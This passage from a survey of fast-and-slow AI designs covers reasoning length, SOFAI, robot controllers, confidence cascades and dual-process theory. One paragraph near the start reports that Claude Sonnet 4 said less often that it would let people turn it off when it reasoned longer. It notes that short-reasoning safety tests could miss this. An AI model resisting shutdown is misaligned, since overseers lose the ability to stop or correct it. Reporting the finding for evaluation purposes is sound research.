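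The researchers varied reasoning length by setting different budgets and, separately, by having the model answer the same question five times and comparing its shorter responses with its longer ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but it didn't fall this way when the researchers changed the budget. R1 may have written more on attempts that had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate under both methods, which is better evidence that longer reasoning itself caused some of the errors.

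A familiar setting could also mislead the models. One question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models treated this as the well-known birthday problem and began a complicated calculation, although the answer was one. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, probably because the distractions made the birthday problem harder to recognise. A router that judges difficulty by a question's appearance could make the same mistake.

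In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, which seem plausible but predicted little in these data. Showing the model other students' habits and grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning is less likely to introduce such errors when the model has evidence to check its ideas against.

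With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed willingness to let people turn it off less often (47% of answers, down from 60%), while o3 did so more often (76%, up from 72%). A safety test that uses only short reasoning could therefore miss behaviour that appears with longer reasoning.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

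### Skipping the chain of thought

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They started its reply with a dummy reasoning section containing only a sentence stating that the thinking was finished. The model then went straight to its solution.

With a limit of 700 tokens, a reasoning model solved 51.3% of the problems from a 2023 mathematics competition when it skipped its reasoning section, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned first. This is partly because a model that reasons first may reach the limit before it finds an answer. With about 3,500 tokens, reasoning first was more accurate on a single attempt. On formal proofs, skipping the reasoning section worked about as well as keeping it and used less than a third of the tokens.

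With this method, the model skips the initial trial and error but still writes out its solution step by step instead of answering immediately. The results therefore don't contradict those of He and colleagues, whose models lost most of their accuracy when they had to answer without any useful written steps.

Ma and colleagues also used the saved tokens to make several attempts at once. When a program could check the proofs, this took a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens of ordinary reasoning. Without a reliable checker, the system needs another way to pick the best attempt, and extra attempts may help less.

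### Pictures and text

In Kelly and colleagues' test, reasoning helped much more on questions about text than on questions about pictures. High effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures. It lowered Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score on pictures from 62.1% to 47.9%. Across 18 models, higher effort added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict rules about the form of the answer, but only 1.9 points on counting objects.

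Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers at the highest settings. This is probably because written reasoning can only use what the model has already taken from the picture. If the model has missed a key partly hidden behind another, recounting in words won't reveal it.

The questions aren't a fair sample of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. But in a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the reverse order. So users who set the effort level by how hard a question seems to them will often choose badly, asking for long reasoning where the model hardly needs it or where it won't help.

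## Systems built from separate fast and slow parts

Effort settings change how long a single model reasons. Other systems have separate fast and slow programs, which can use different methods, and a rule for combining them. To find out whether this helps, researchers need to compare the combined system with each part alone and, ideally, with a single-part system that uses as much time or computation.

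### SOFAI and its controller

The research programme that Booch and colleagues began in 2020 led to SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in full. The researchers wanted a general design that would make better decisions in less time than a fast or a slow solver alone, and they weren't trying to copy the brain.

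SOFAI's fast solvers rely on past experience, usually through machine learning. Its slow solvers reason about the problem at hand, usually with explicit rules. A fast solver always answers first, and a slow solver runs only if a separate controller calls it:

1. The fast solver proposes a solution and reports how confident it is.
2. The controller checks whether the proposal is good enough, using the confidence level, the solver's past record and a quality threshold. It accepts a good proposal, and it also accepts a doubtful one if there is no time to run a slow solver.
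3. If the proposal fails the check and the task requires a fully correct answer, the controller calls a slow solver.
4. If the task allows partly correct answers, the controller compares the expected gain from the slow solver with its cost, and calls it only if the gain is large enough.

Because the controller is separate, an engineer can add or remove a solver without changing the others. Like a router for language models, the controller can evaluate a fast answer without comparing it with a second answer.

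### Crossing a grid

In one experiment, SOFAI had to cross a grid to a goal whose position it didn't know. It lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each rule it broke, for example by entering a penalised square, and it gained 10 for reaching the goal. The test used ten random grids, with 500 trips across each (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*).

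The fast solver picks the move that has led to the best results on earlier trips. The slow solver uses a model of human choice in which attention shifts between two aims, avoiding penalties and keeping the path short, until the preference for one move reaches a threshold. Its estimates of how well each move serves these aims come from earlier reinforcement learning, so it weighs stored values and doesn't search ahead.

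The controller accepts the fast solver's move if the trip is going about as well as usual and the solver has a good enough record. Otherwise, it calls the slow solver when

expected gain + reflection ≥ expected time for the slow solver / time remaining

The gain is scaled so that it can be compared with the cost. *Reflection* is a correction that the controller learns between trips. After every 25 trips, the controller replays some recent ones with only the slow solver, and it raises the correction if the replays score better.

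Suppose the expected gain is 0.3, reflection is 0 and the slow solver needs 20 milliseconds. With 100 milliseconds left, the slow solver would use 0.2 of the remaining time, which is less than the expected gain, so the controller calls it. With 40 milliseconds left, it would use 0.5 of the remaining time, so the controller keeps the fast move. If replays had raised reflection to 0.25, expected gain and reflection would add up to 0.55, and the controller would call the slow solver even with 40 milliseconds left.

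| Solver | Average reward | Average path length | Average time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alone | −622 | 21.6 | 26 |
| Slow alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 |
| SOFAI | −156 | 16.3 | 100 |

In Fabiano and colleagues' own figures, SOFAI took longer than the fast solver, and its paths were longer than the slow solver's. This contradicts their claim that SOFAI did better than either solver on all three measures. SOFAI's higher reward came from breaking fewer rules. If every trip reached the goal, the points imply that SOFAI broke about 2.0 rules per trip and the slow solver about 3.4.

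The fast solver partly caused the long paths, because always repeating the most successful move could trap it in a loop. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also tried a version of the fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time. Using this version, SOFAI beat the slow solver on every measure, with a reward of −122, a path length of 9.4 and a time of 70 milliseconds.

SOFAI's advantage in reward disappeared when the researchers ran similar tests on a newer computer to study the controller's settings. With the original fast solver and the same number of penalised kinds of move, SOFAI's reward was −211, compared with −158 for the slow solver alone, and its paths were four times as long. SOFAI also earned less than the slow solver when it used the fast solver that makes some random moves. In an easier set of grids, SOFAI and the slow solver earned almost the same. With either fast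 solver, SOFAI was still faster than the slow solver, so the saving in time is much better established than the gain in quality.

Rewards also varied greatly from trip to trip. In the main experiment, the standard deviation was larger than the average for all three systems. Trips across the same grid probably have similar results, so one or two difficult grids out of ten could change the ranking.

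As SOFAI gained experience, it came to rely on its fast solver, which made most of the moves after about 150 trips. The fast solver could draw on records of the slow solver's earlier moves, a simple way of storing the results of deliberation. When the researchers supplied a fast solver that moved at random, SOFAI continued to rely mainly on the slow one. Raising SOFAI's risk-aversion setting from the lowest level to the highest increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and reduced broken rules from 1.75 to 0.94 per trip.

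The main comparison doesn't include a single solver that takes the same time as SOFAI. The slow solver stops deliberating when a preference reaches a threshold. Lowering that threshold until the solver took 100 milliseconds would have shown whether SOFAI's savings came from combining two solvers or just from deliberating less.

### Planning with a language model

The other experiment used planning problems, such as finding a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model trained to write a complete plan. Fabiano and colleagues paired it with one of two established planning programs. FastDownward aims for the shortest plan, while LPG uses local search, repeatedly changing parts of an initial, flawed plan. Each system attempted 100 problems in each of six domains, with a limit of 60 seconds per solver.

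| Planner | Average time (seconds) | Correct plans | Optimal (shortest) plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| FastDownward alone | 17.07 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.72 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.2% |

The controller made a simpler decision than on the grid. A program simulated each of Plansformer's plans and counted how many goals the plan achieved. The controller accepted the plan if it achieved them all, and otherwise called the slow planner if there was time. It never had to compare expected gain with cost, so these results don't test that part of the design.

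LPG, the designated slow solver, was more than three times as fast as Plansformer and solved every problem. Plansformer's plans were better, though, with about 96% of its correct plans optimal (68.0 out of 70.8), compared with 45.5% of LPG's. The combination therefore took almost four times as long as LPG alone but found optimal plans much more often. The extra planning time could be worthwhile for a robot that will spend several minutes carrying out the plan.

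Fabiano and colleagues suggest that SOFAI with LPG is the most effective system, partly because of its average optimality, but SOFAI with FastDownward found a larger number of optimal plans. FastDownward alone found as many optimal plans as SOFAI with LPG but took seven times as long.

SOFAI with FastDownward is better evidence for using two parts, because it solved more problems than FastDownward alone in about half the time. But LPG alone solved all of them in under a second. The comparison doesn't include LPG with an extra 1.8 seconds to look for a shorter plan, which would be the obvious single-part alternative to SOFAI with LPG.

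### When a fast first attempt saves time

Trying the fast solver first adds its running time to every problem. If it takes *f* seconds, the slow solver takes *s* seconds, and the controller accepts a proportion *p* of the fast answers, the average time is about

f + (1 − p)s

The combination is faster than the slow solver alone only if *f*, the fast solver's time, is less than *p* × *s*, where *p* is the share of problems the fast solver solves and *s* is the slow solver's time. On block-stacking problems, the fast solver, Plansformer, took 2.24 seconds and solved 68%, while the slow solver, FastDownward, averaged 42.07 seconds. The expected time for the combined system, SOFAI, is therefore 2.24 + 0.32 × 42.07 = 15.7 seconds, close to the 16.5 that Fabiano and colleagues measured. In a simpler domain about ferries, FastDownward needed only 0.08 seconds, so SOFAI took about 25 times as long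 as FastDownward alone, even though Plansformer solved 99% of the problems.

Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in their SOFAI-style planner for a simulated robot. Adding a fast network to a slow planner that averaged 0.657 seconds raised the average to 0.983 seconds. Adding it to a slower planner lowered the average from 5.708 seconds to 4.979. Even then, the slowest tenth of runs took more than 8.1 seconds with the network, compared with more than 7.1 without it, because a failed fast attempt delays the slow planner. The routes were also lower in quality on average, because the controller accepted any route from the network that reached the goal safely.

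The combination with the more computationally demanding planner succeeded on 85.1% of problems, compared with 84.8% for that planner alone. The less demanding planner alone succeeded on 82.0% and took less than a seventh as long as the combination, so it may be the best choice for a robot that can accept a slightly higher failure rate.

Yan and colleagues also tried giving the higher-compute planner the network's failed route as a starting point. This didn't reliably save time, and it sometimes led the planner into the same dead end. Passing information from the slow planners to the fast network worked better. The network's own success rate rose from 36% to 50% as it learned from the lower-compute planner's successes, but only from 26% to 30% when it learned from the higher-compute planner. The lower-compute planner makes short, local corrections, which are easier to imitate than long routes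 that depend on the whole map.

A newer version of SOFAI also gives the fast solver more help. In *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024), a language model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. A program can quickly check the colouring by looking at each link. If it is wrong, the controller returns feedback and examples, and the model tries again. The controller calls the slow solver only after a set number of failures. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Repeated attempts may raise the share of problems the fast solver gets right, but they also take time, so the same calculation applies.

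### Robots that run both parts at once

A humanoid robot's joints need a steady stream of commands, even while a larger model is still interpreting the scene. *Helix*, a control system that the American robotics company Figure announced in 2025, therefore runs two networks at the same time.

The larger network, which Figure calls System 2, is a vision-language model. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "Pick up the desert item" and produces a list of numbers representing what the robot should do. The smaller network, System 1, combines the latest list with its own visual input and outputs movement commands. The chip company NVIDIA presented a similar design in *GR00T N1* (2025).

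| System | Part | Parameters | Updates per second | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | Vision-language model | 7 billion | 7–9 | 111–143 milliseconds |
| Helix | Movement network | 80 million | 200 | 5 milliseconds |
| GR00T N1 | Vision-language model | 1.34 billion | 10 | 100 milliseconds |
| GR00T N1 | Movement network | about 0.86 billion | 120 | 8.3 milliseconds |

Figure separated the parts because a robot's hand needs corrections more often than the large network can supply them. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 6 centimetres in the 125 milliseconds between typical updates from the large network, but only 2.5 millimetres in the 5 milliseconds between the small network's commands. If a cup starts to slip, the small network can adjust the grip many times before the large one has finished processing the next image. The goal of picking up the cup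 rarely changes that quickly, so the small network can safely use a slightly outdated goal.

Figure trains the two networks together, so errors in movement also change how the large network represents the goal. During training, it gives the large network slightly older information than the small one to match the delay on a real robot. Each network has its own processor, and neither waits for the other.

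Designers need a small, fast network mainly so that the robot can react to what it sees, since one large network could also produce commands at a high rate. A large network that ran ten times a second could supply 120 commands per second by producing 12 actions per run, but the robot would carry out each group without using any new images. GR00T N1 also produces actions in groups. Its movement network generates 16 future actions at a time, starting from random numbers and refining them in four steps. This takes 63.9 milliseconds, while 16 actions last 133 milliseconds at 120 per second. If the network computes one group at a time, it can use new information at most about 16 times a second, so GR00T N1 is less responsive than its 120 commands per second suggest.

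This arrangement has little in common with SOFAI's. The two networks run all the time and do different jobs, so they don't produce competing answers and the system doesn't switch between them. The large network doesn't search or write out its reasoning. GR00T N1 passes on the numbers from the twelfth layer of its language model instead of the last, which NVIDIA found faster and more successful. The labels "System 1" and "System 2" here mainly separate quick control of movement from slower interpretation of the scene and the instruction.

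Figure reports that Helix runs as fast as its quickest single-task networks and can pick up thousands of unfamiliar objects. Figure gives no results for a single network using as much computation. NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1 did better in simulation than leading systems that learn by imitation. The comparison is between whole systems, so the advantage could come from the training data, the size of the model or the division into two parts.

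In 2026 Figure added a third layer, System 0. *Introducing Helix 02* describes it as a network with 10 million parameters that handles balance and coordination 1,000 times a second. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement data and replaced about 109,500 lines of hand-written code. System 1 now sets targets for every joint, and System 0 works out how to reach them. In a demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions. The announcement doesn't compare this design with a two-part or single-part version.

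Figure's next model, Helix 2.5, had a more informative test. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that robots tried to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 homes where they had never been. They completed the whole task 56% of the time, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on a large collection of recorded human activity. This is strong evidence that the data helps, but both versions had the same design, so the comparison can't show whether separate fast and slow parts help.

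Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also pairs two models, one that interprets the physical world and plans several steps ahead and another that controls the robot's movements. Because the slower model makes plans, it resembles deliberate thought more closely than Helix's slower part does.

### Models that return only a decision

The one-pass models that Roitman calls *System 1 decision models* choose from a short list of answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5 for how urgent a customer's message is. Roitman argues that a general language model is wasteful for such choices because it writes text when the program needs only a label or a probability. Roitman estimates that it can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a specialised model, depending on the size of the models and how a company runs them.

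The specialised models, which include several older kinds of network and newer commercial products, give a probability for each option. For a billing complaint, a model might return 85% for "accounts", 10% for "technical support" and 5% for "sales". The program can act on the most likely option, or pass the question to a slower model if that option's probability is too low. Engineers call this arrangement a *cascade*.

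A fixed list of options makes a model fast but can hide mistakes. If the options' probabilities must add up to 100%, the model has to give some option a fairly high probability even when none fits. Adding a "none of these" option helps only if the model reliably chooses it when no other option fits.

### Calibration

A cascade works only if the fast model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct.

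Training can encourage this with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. One example is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it reports 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it overstates its confidence and reports 0.9, its average penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

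To decide when to think longer, a cascade needs a model whose confidence is well calibrated and also high on some cases and low on others. If 10% of all emails are spam, a model that gives every email a 10% chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated, but a program can't use those identical scores to choose which emails need a closer look.

Roitman says the confidence that language models express in words is notoriously poorly calibrated. This also matters for SOFAI, because its controller uses the fast solver's reported confidence. SOFAI's planning experiment avoided the problem by checking each plan, but no program can check whether a customer's message is really urgent.

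### Setting the threshold

Suppose a company sorts 1,000 customer messages. Sending one to the wrong department costs $1 in wasted time. A slow model costs 2 cents per message and is right 98% of the time, so using it costs an average of 2 cents for the model plus 2 cents for mistakes. Accepting an answer from the fast model costs (1 − confidence) × $1 in mistakes. The two costs are equal at a confidence of 96%. In general,

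threshold = accuracy of the slow model − (price of a slow answer / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake cost only 10 cents, the threshold would be 0.98 − 0.20, or 78%. This rule again weighs the value of computation, using the fast model's confidence to estimate how much further thinking would help.

Now suppose the fast model is calibrated and its answers fall into three groups:

| Fast model's confidence | Messages | Cost of accepting its answers | Cost of using the slow model |
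|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | **$7** | $28 |
| 90% | 200 | $20 | **$8** |
| 60% | 100 | $40 | **$4** |

With a threshold of 96%, the company accepts the fast model's answers for the first group and sends the other two groups to the slow model. The total cost is $19, compared with $67 for using the fast model alone and $40 for using the slow model alone. If the fast model costs a hundredth as much to run as the slow one, running it on all 1,000 messages adds 20 cents.

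The savings disappear if the fast model is overconfident. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in its answers in the first group, but only 90% of them are right. The company then pays $70 for mistakes in that group, and the cascade costs $82, about twice as much as using the slow model alone. The switch can't detect this because its only input is the reported confidence.

A common measure, the *expected calibration error*, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across all the answers. Here 70% of the answers have a gap of 9 points, so the error is 0.7 × 0.09, or about 6 percentage points. All of it comes from the messages that nobody checks again. The company could correct it by checking a sample of accepted answers and replacing the 99% confidence figure with the accuracy it finds. The correction may stop working if customers begin to write about different problems.

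The example also assumes that the slow model is equally accurate on every message. In practice, messages that are hard for the fast model are often hard for the slow one too. If the slow model is right on only 90% of the doubtful messages, passing one on costs 2 cents plus an average of 10 cents for mistakes. The threshold then falls to 88%, and the company should keep the fast model's answers for the middle group. An engineer therefore needs to know the slow model's accuracy on the messages it will receive, rather than its average accuracy on all messages.

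Roitman's price and speed figures compare specialised models with general language models, so they don't show that a cascade is better than a single model of the same total cost. In the example, the cascade uses the slow model for 300 of the 1,000 messages and costs $6.20, or 0.62 cents per message. A fair test would compare it with one medium-sized model that also costs 0.62 cents per message. The cascade makes 13 mistakes on average, so the single model would have to get 98.7% of messages right to match it.

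## Arguments for and against the human template

Few systems with separate fast and slow parts have been compared fairly with a single-part system, so the case for copying the human design rests partly on general arguments. One is based on the resources that thinking requires, and another on the different strengths of neural networks and symbolic programs.

### Why two systems might be better than one

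Any system with limited time should think harder about some problems than others. That alone doesn't explain why it should have two ways of thinking "rather than, say, one or 93", as Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) put it in *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*. Their explanation has four premises:

1. More computation usually leads to a better decision, but it takes time and effort.
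2. Problems differ in how much computation they are worth.
3. Working out the ideal amount for every problem is too hard. A limited mind can instead choose from a small set of systems, each of which does a different amount of computation.
4. Each system added to the set makes this choice harder.

In simplified form, the best set of systems maximises

average of (quality of decision − cost of thinking), using the best system for each problem − cost of choosing a system

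Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, had already studied this trade-off in a single choice between two options and in planning under uncertainty. The best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how much effort it took to choose between systems. When two was the best number, one system was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. The 2021 paper adds that under a plausible range of conditions, the fast system should not deliberate at all.

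An invented example shows how having two systems can be best. A fast system is right 70% of the time with no penalty for thinking, a medium one is right 85% of the time with a penalty of 5 points, and a slow one is right 95% of the time with a penalty of 15 points. The table gives the expected reward minus the penalty.

| Value of a right answer | Share of problems | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
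| 10 | 60% | **7** | 3.5 | −5.5 |
| 60 | 20% | 42 | **46** | 42 |
| 300 | 20% | 210 | 250 | **270** |
| Average | | 54.6 | **61.3** | 59.1 |

A mind with only one system does best with the medium one, which averages 61.3. If choosing between systems carries no penalty, having both the fast and slow systems raises the average to 66.6, and having all three raises it only to 67.4. If choosing lowers the average by 2 points for each system after the first, two systems average 64.6 and three average 63.4, so two is the best number. The best pair is the fast and slow systems, even though the medium system is the best one to have alone.

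If every right answer were worth 60, the medium system would be enough. Three systems would be best if having to choose among them took off only half a point for each extra system.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, base a similar design on compression, arguing that an agent benefits from behaviour that has a short description. For example, "take the usual route unless the bridge is closed" is much shorter than a separate instruction for every day of the year. A simple mechanism can handle the usual route and a more complex one the exceptions. Moskovitz and colleagues apply the same model to findings on executive control, learning from rewards, and judgment.

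Milli and colleagues' argument is a good reason to vary the amount of thinking, but not to copy the whole human design. Their systems only have to differ in how much they compute, so a single language model with two effort settings would qualify.

The case for two systems also depends on how much is lost in choosing between systems. Milli and colleagues point out that this loss remains even if a mind chooses by learned association, without reasoning, because with more options it takes longer to learn which to use, and mistakes along the way can be serious. The same is true of a router for language models. But a company can train a router once and use it for millions of requests, so the loss per request may be tiny. In the example, three systems beat two when each extra system takes away less than 0.8 points. By this argument, machines should often have more than two levels of thinking.

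A system can also decide after each step whether to take another, instead of choosing in advance. Each decision has only two options, but the system can think for any length of time. People may do something similar. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* reports that people in a three-step task planned ahead to some depth and relied on habitual values for later steps. They planned less far ahead when under more time pressure. Their behaviour covered a range between habit and planning, which is hard to describe as a switch between two systems.

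### The case for combining neural and symbolic parts

The other argument for the template, which Booch and colleagues helped popularise, is that an intelligent system should include both neural networks and symbolic programs. It needs to learn from messy data, which neural networks do well, and to apply rules exactly, as symbolic programs do.

Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, trace this idea to a dilemma that Paul Smolensky described in 1991. Human thought seems to follow logical rules, but programs built from such rules are too rigid to behave intelligently. One solution is to combine a rule-based system with a statistical one, such as a neural network. Gronchi and Perini think psychology can help designers decide how the two should interact, because psychologists have studied that question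 for decades. A program based on a default-interventionist theory would let its symbolic part correct the neural part's answer, while one based on a parallel theory would run both parts and combine their results.

Their main example of the need for symbols is an exchange with ChatGPT-4 in November 2023. They asked how many times the digit 9 appears in the numbers from 1 to 100, and it correctly answered 20. When they told it the answer was 19, it agreed. This is weak evidence for a hybrid design, because the version they used already had a plug-in for solving mathematical problems symbolically and still didn't stick to its correct answer.

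Psychological theories also describe human limitations that engineers would not want to copy. In a three-stage model from Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, several intuitive answers compete, and a person who notices a conflict may either reason toward a better answer or just find reasons to keep the original one. Gronchi and Perini accept that AI should only take inspiration from such models and leave out the human limitations. The theories may also lack the detail designers need. Purcell and colleagues describe them as "largely verbal and underspecified".

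Sun (2024) argues in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* that language models correspond to human intuition and instinct and need separate symbolic processes for rigorous logic. Sun cites several studies in which models behaved like people. In one, a model predicted other people's false beliefs correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for human participants. In another, a model reasoned more accurately when the logical conclusion was also believable.

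Resemblances like these don't show that the underlying processes are alike, because a model trained on human writing can learn to reproduce people's judgments, including their mistakes, through different processes. Sun also cites a 2023 assessment, made before developers trained models to reason at length, that GPT-4 captured fast processes but not slow ones.

### An argument from complexity theory

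In the master's thesis *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), Riedmiller formalizes the hybrid argument mathematically. Riedmiller treats neural networks as System 1 and symbolic programs as System 2, and argues that intelligence needs both.

The case for System 2 starts from the premise that an intelligent reasoner with unlimited time and memory should be able to solve any problem a computer can solve, a property called *Turing completeness*. To do this, it has to store intermediate results and use them later. Ordinary programming languages allow this, but a single pass through a neural network doesn't.

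The first argument for System 1 is that time is limited. Suppose someone wants to collect every brand of candy bar in the country while visiting as few shops as possible. For 100 brands, Riedmiller estimates that an exact method could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 4 × 10²² years at one step per second. A *greedy* method goes next to the shop that sells the most brands still missing from the collection. It takes about 10,000 steps, or under three hours, though it may visit up to 5.6 times as many shops as necessary. Many planning problems are at least this hard, so a reasoner often needs a quick approximation.

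But the greedy method is a list of explicit rules, which a symbolic program can follow without a neural network. The need for fast approximations therefore doesn't show a need for neural ones. Riedmiller replies that finding such a shortcut for a new problem is hard, and that learned patterns could provide shortcuts more flexibly. This is a reasonable argument for learning, but it doesn't show that neural computation and fast computation are the same thing.

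AI systems often don't fit the pairing of fast with neural and slow with symbolic. In SOFAI's planning tests, one of the symbolic planners was faster than the neural network it was meant to back up. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens is slow, but a neural network generates every token. Slow computation is also not always more accurate. GPT-4o, for example, did worse on artificial grammars after reasoning.

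Sun avoids part of this problem by defining the two types of process without using speed. In Sun's theory, implicit processes are approximate and use representations spread over many units, while explicit processes are precise and use symbols. This definition is more consistent, but it drops the contrast between fast and slow that attracted many AI designers to the comparison.

### Could a System 1 model reason?

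Riedmiller quotes the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who called current AI a "giant pseudo System 1". On this view, language models extract patterns from their training data and can't think more deeply when the patterns fail. If so, they should do badly on problems with many steps that depend on one another. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, whom Riedmiller also quotes, compared getting a language model to reason to mowing the lawn with a car.

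The prediction holds for answers produced in a single pass, which allows only a limited number of dependent steps, but it has failed for models that write out their reasoning. R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics without a symbolic reasoner to help it answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

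In 2025, Riedmiller accepted that a language model with a chain of thought can be Turing complete in theory but doubted that this holds in practice, partly because models sometimes reach correct answers after faulty written steps. However, He and colleagues found that removing the steps greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the steps generally contribute to the answers.

Riedmiller's other reason was a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues, in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once a problem required enough steps, even when the prompt included a correct method. A small error rate at each step could produce much the same result even in a model that is able to reason. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes would complete 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time.

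A symbolic program could carry out all 5,000 steps almost without error. The collapse is therefore a strong argument for giving language models exact tools, such as calculators and proof checkers, for long routine computations. OpenAI's proof also has a formal version for a proof checker. This supports a weaker form of the hybrid argument, in which a symbolic part makes reasoning more reliable but isn't necessary for it.

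### One model with two labels

Roitman calls language models System 2 machines, while Kambhampati's group and Sun put them on the side of System 1. They mostly agree about how the models work. Roitman sorts systems by whether they need many passes to produce an answer, Kambhampati's group by whether they rely on learned patterns, and Sun by how they represent information. These features belong together in the traditional table of contrasts, but a language model combines System 2's serial output with System 1's learned associations.

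Even with a single criterion, whether a model counts as System 1 or System 2 can depend on how someone uses it. Roitman considers estimating the probability that an email is spam by asking a language model repeatedly and counting how often it answers "yes". Coming within 10 percentage points of the model's underlying probability with 95% confidence may take 97 runs, and coming within 1 point may take 9,604. An engineer could instead use a single pass to read off the probability that the network gives to "yes" as its first token, though Roitman warns that this figure may be poorly calibrated. If the criterion is the number of passes, the same network is System 2 under the first method and System 1 under the second.

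*The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on De Neys's theory of human reasoning, concludes that researchers must test how far a process has the features of either system. The same advice applies to AI. The table compares a forward pass with Type 1 processing, and chain of thought and tree search with Type 2, using the features listed by Evans and Stanovich. It leaves out consciousness, which has no agreed test.

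| Feature (Type 1 / Type 2) | Forward pass | Chain of thought | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | | | |
| Autonomous / not autonomous | **Fits:** runs on any input | **Partly:** a setting or a learned habit can start it | **Partly:** runs when another program calls it |
| Doesn't need working memory / needs it | **Fits:** can't write down a result and start again | **Fits:** the text holds intermediate results | **Fits:** the tree stores positions and results |
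| No hypothetical thinking / supports it | **Partly:** some chess networks look ahead | **Partly:** can state a supposition, but keeps it in the same text as the facts | **Fits:** keeps imagined positions apart from the real one |
| **Correlates** | | | |
| Fast / slow | **Fits** | **Fits** | **Partly:** a short search can take milliseconds |
| Parallel / serial | **Partly:** parallel within a layer, serial between layers | **Fits:** one token at a time | **Partly:** can examine several branches at once |
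| High capacity / limited capacity | **Fits:** draws on everything the network has learned | **Fails:** can hold far more than a person's working memory | **Fails:** can hold thousands of positions |
| Associative / rule-based | **Partly:** can also carry out simple calculations | **Partly:** learned habits produce each step | **Partly:** a fixed rule guides the search, but often uses learned estimates |
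| Biased / correct | **Fails:** ChatGPT-4 solved most reflection problems without written reasoning | **Fails:** reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy | **Partly:** reliable if the rules and evaluations are |

Working memory is the only feature that fits in all three columns, but the capacity row shows how much that memory differs from a person's.

### Which human limits apply to machines?

Evans and Stanovich's argument that the mind accepts fast answers by default depends on human working memory being scarce. A computer can run many copies of a model at once, each with its own text, so it can deliberate about several questions at the same time. It can also start a fast and a slow process together. Sloman's parallel design is therefore more practical for a machine than for a person, although a system that uses both answers must still wait for the slow one.

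A defender of the template can reply that machines have other scarce resources. Computation takes money and electricity, and a falling robot can't pause to think. These limits are a good reason to use less computation on easy problems, but they don't show that a machine should economise in the way that people do. A robot company can buy a second processor and run both networks all the time, as Figure does.

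Machines can also change the amount of computation in small steps. A tree search can run one simulation or a million, and a user can set almost any limit on a model's reasoning tokens. Evans and Stanovich would call these variations different modes of slow thinking, which leave the difference in type between fast and slow thinking intact. For a language model, that difference would then be between answering at once and writing at least one intermediate step.

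Even the boundary between answering directly and writing out steps is gradual, since Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems imply that the first few written steps add little to what a model can do. A designer who thinks only about whether to turn reasoning on or off could miss the more useful question of how many steps a problem needs.

### Slow thinking as repeated fast thinking

In chapters of the 2009 book *In Two Minds*, the philosophers Peter Carruthers and Keith Frankish argue that fast processes produce slow thinking without a separate mechanism. They do this by running in cycles, with the results of each cycle becoming the input to the next.

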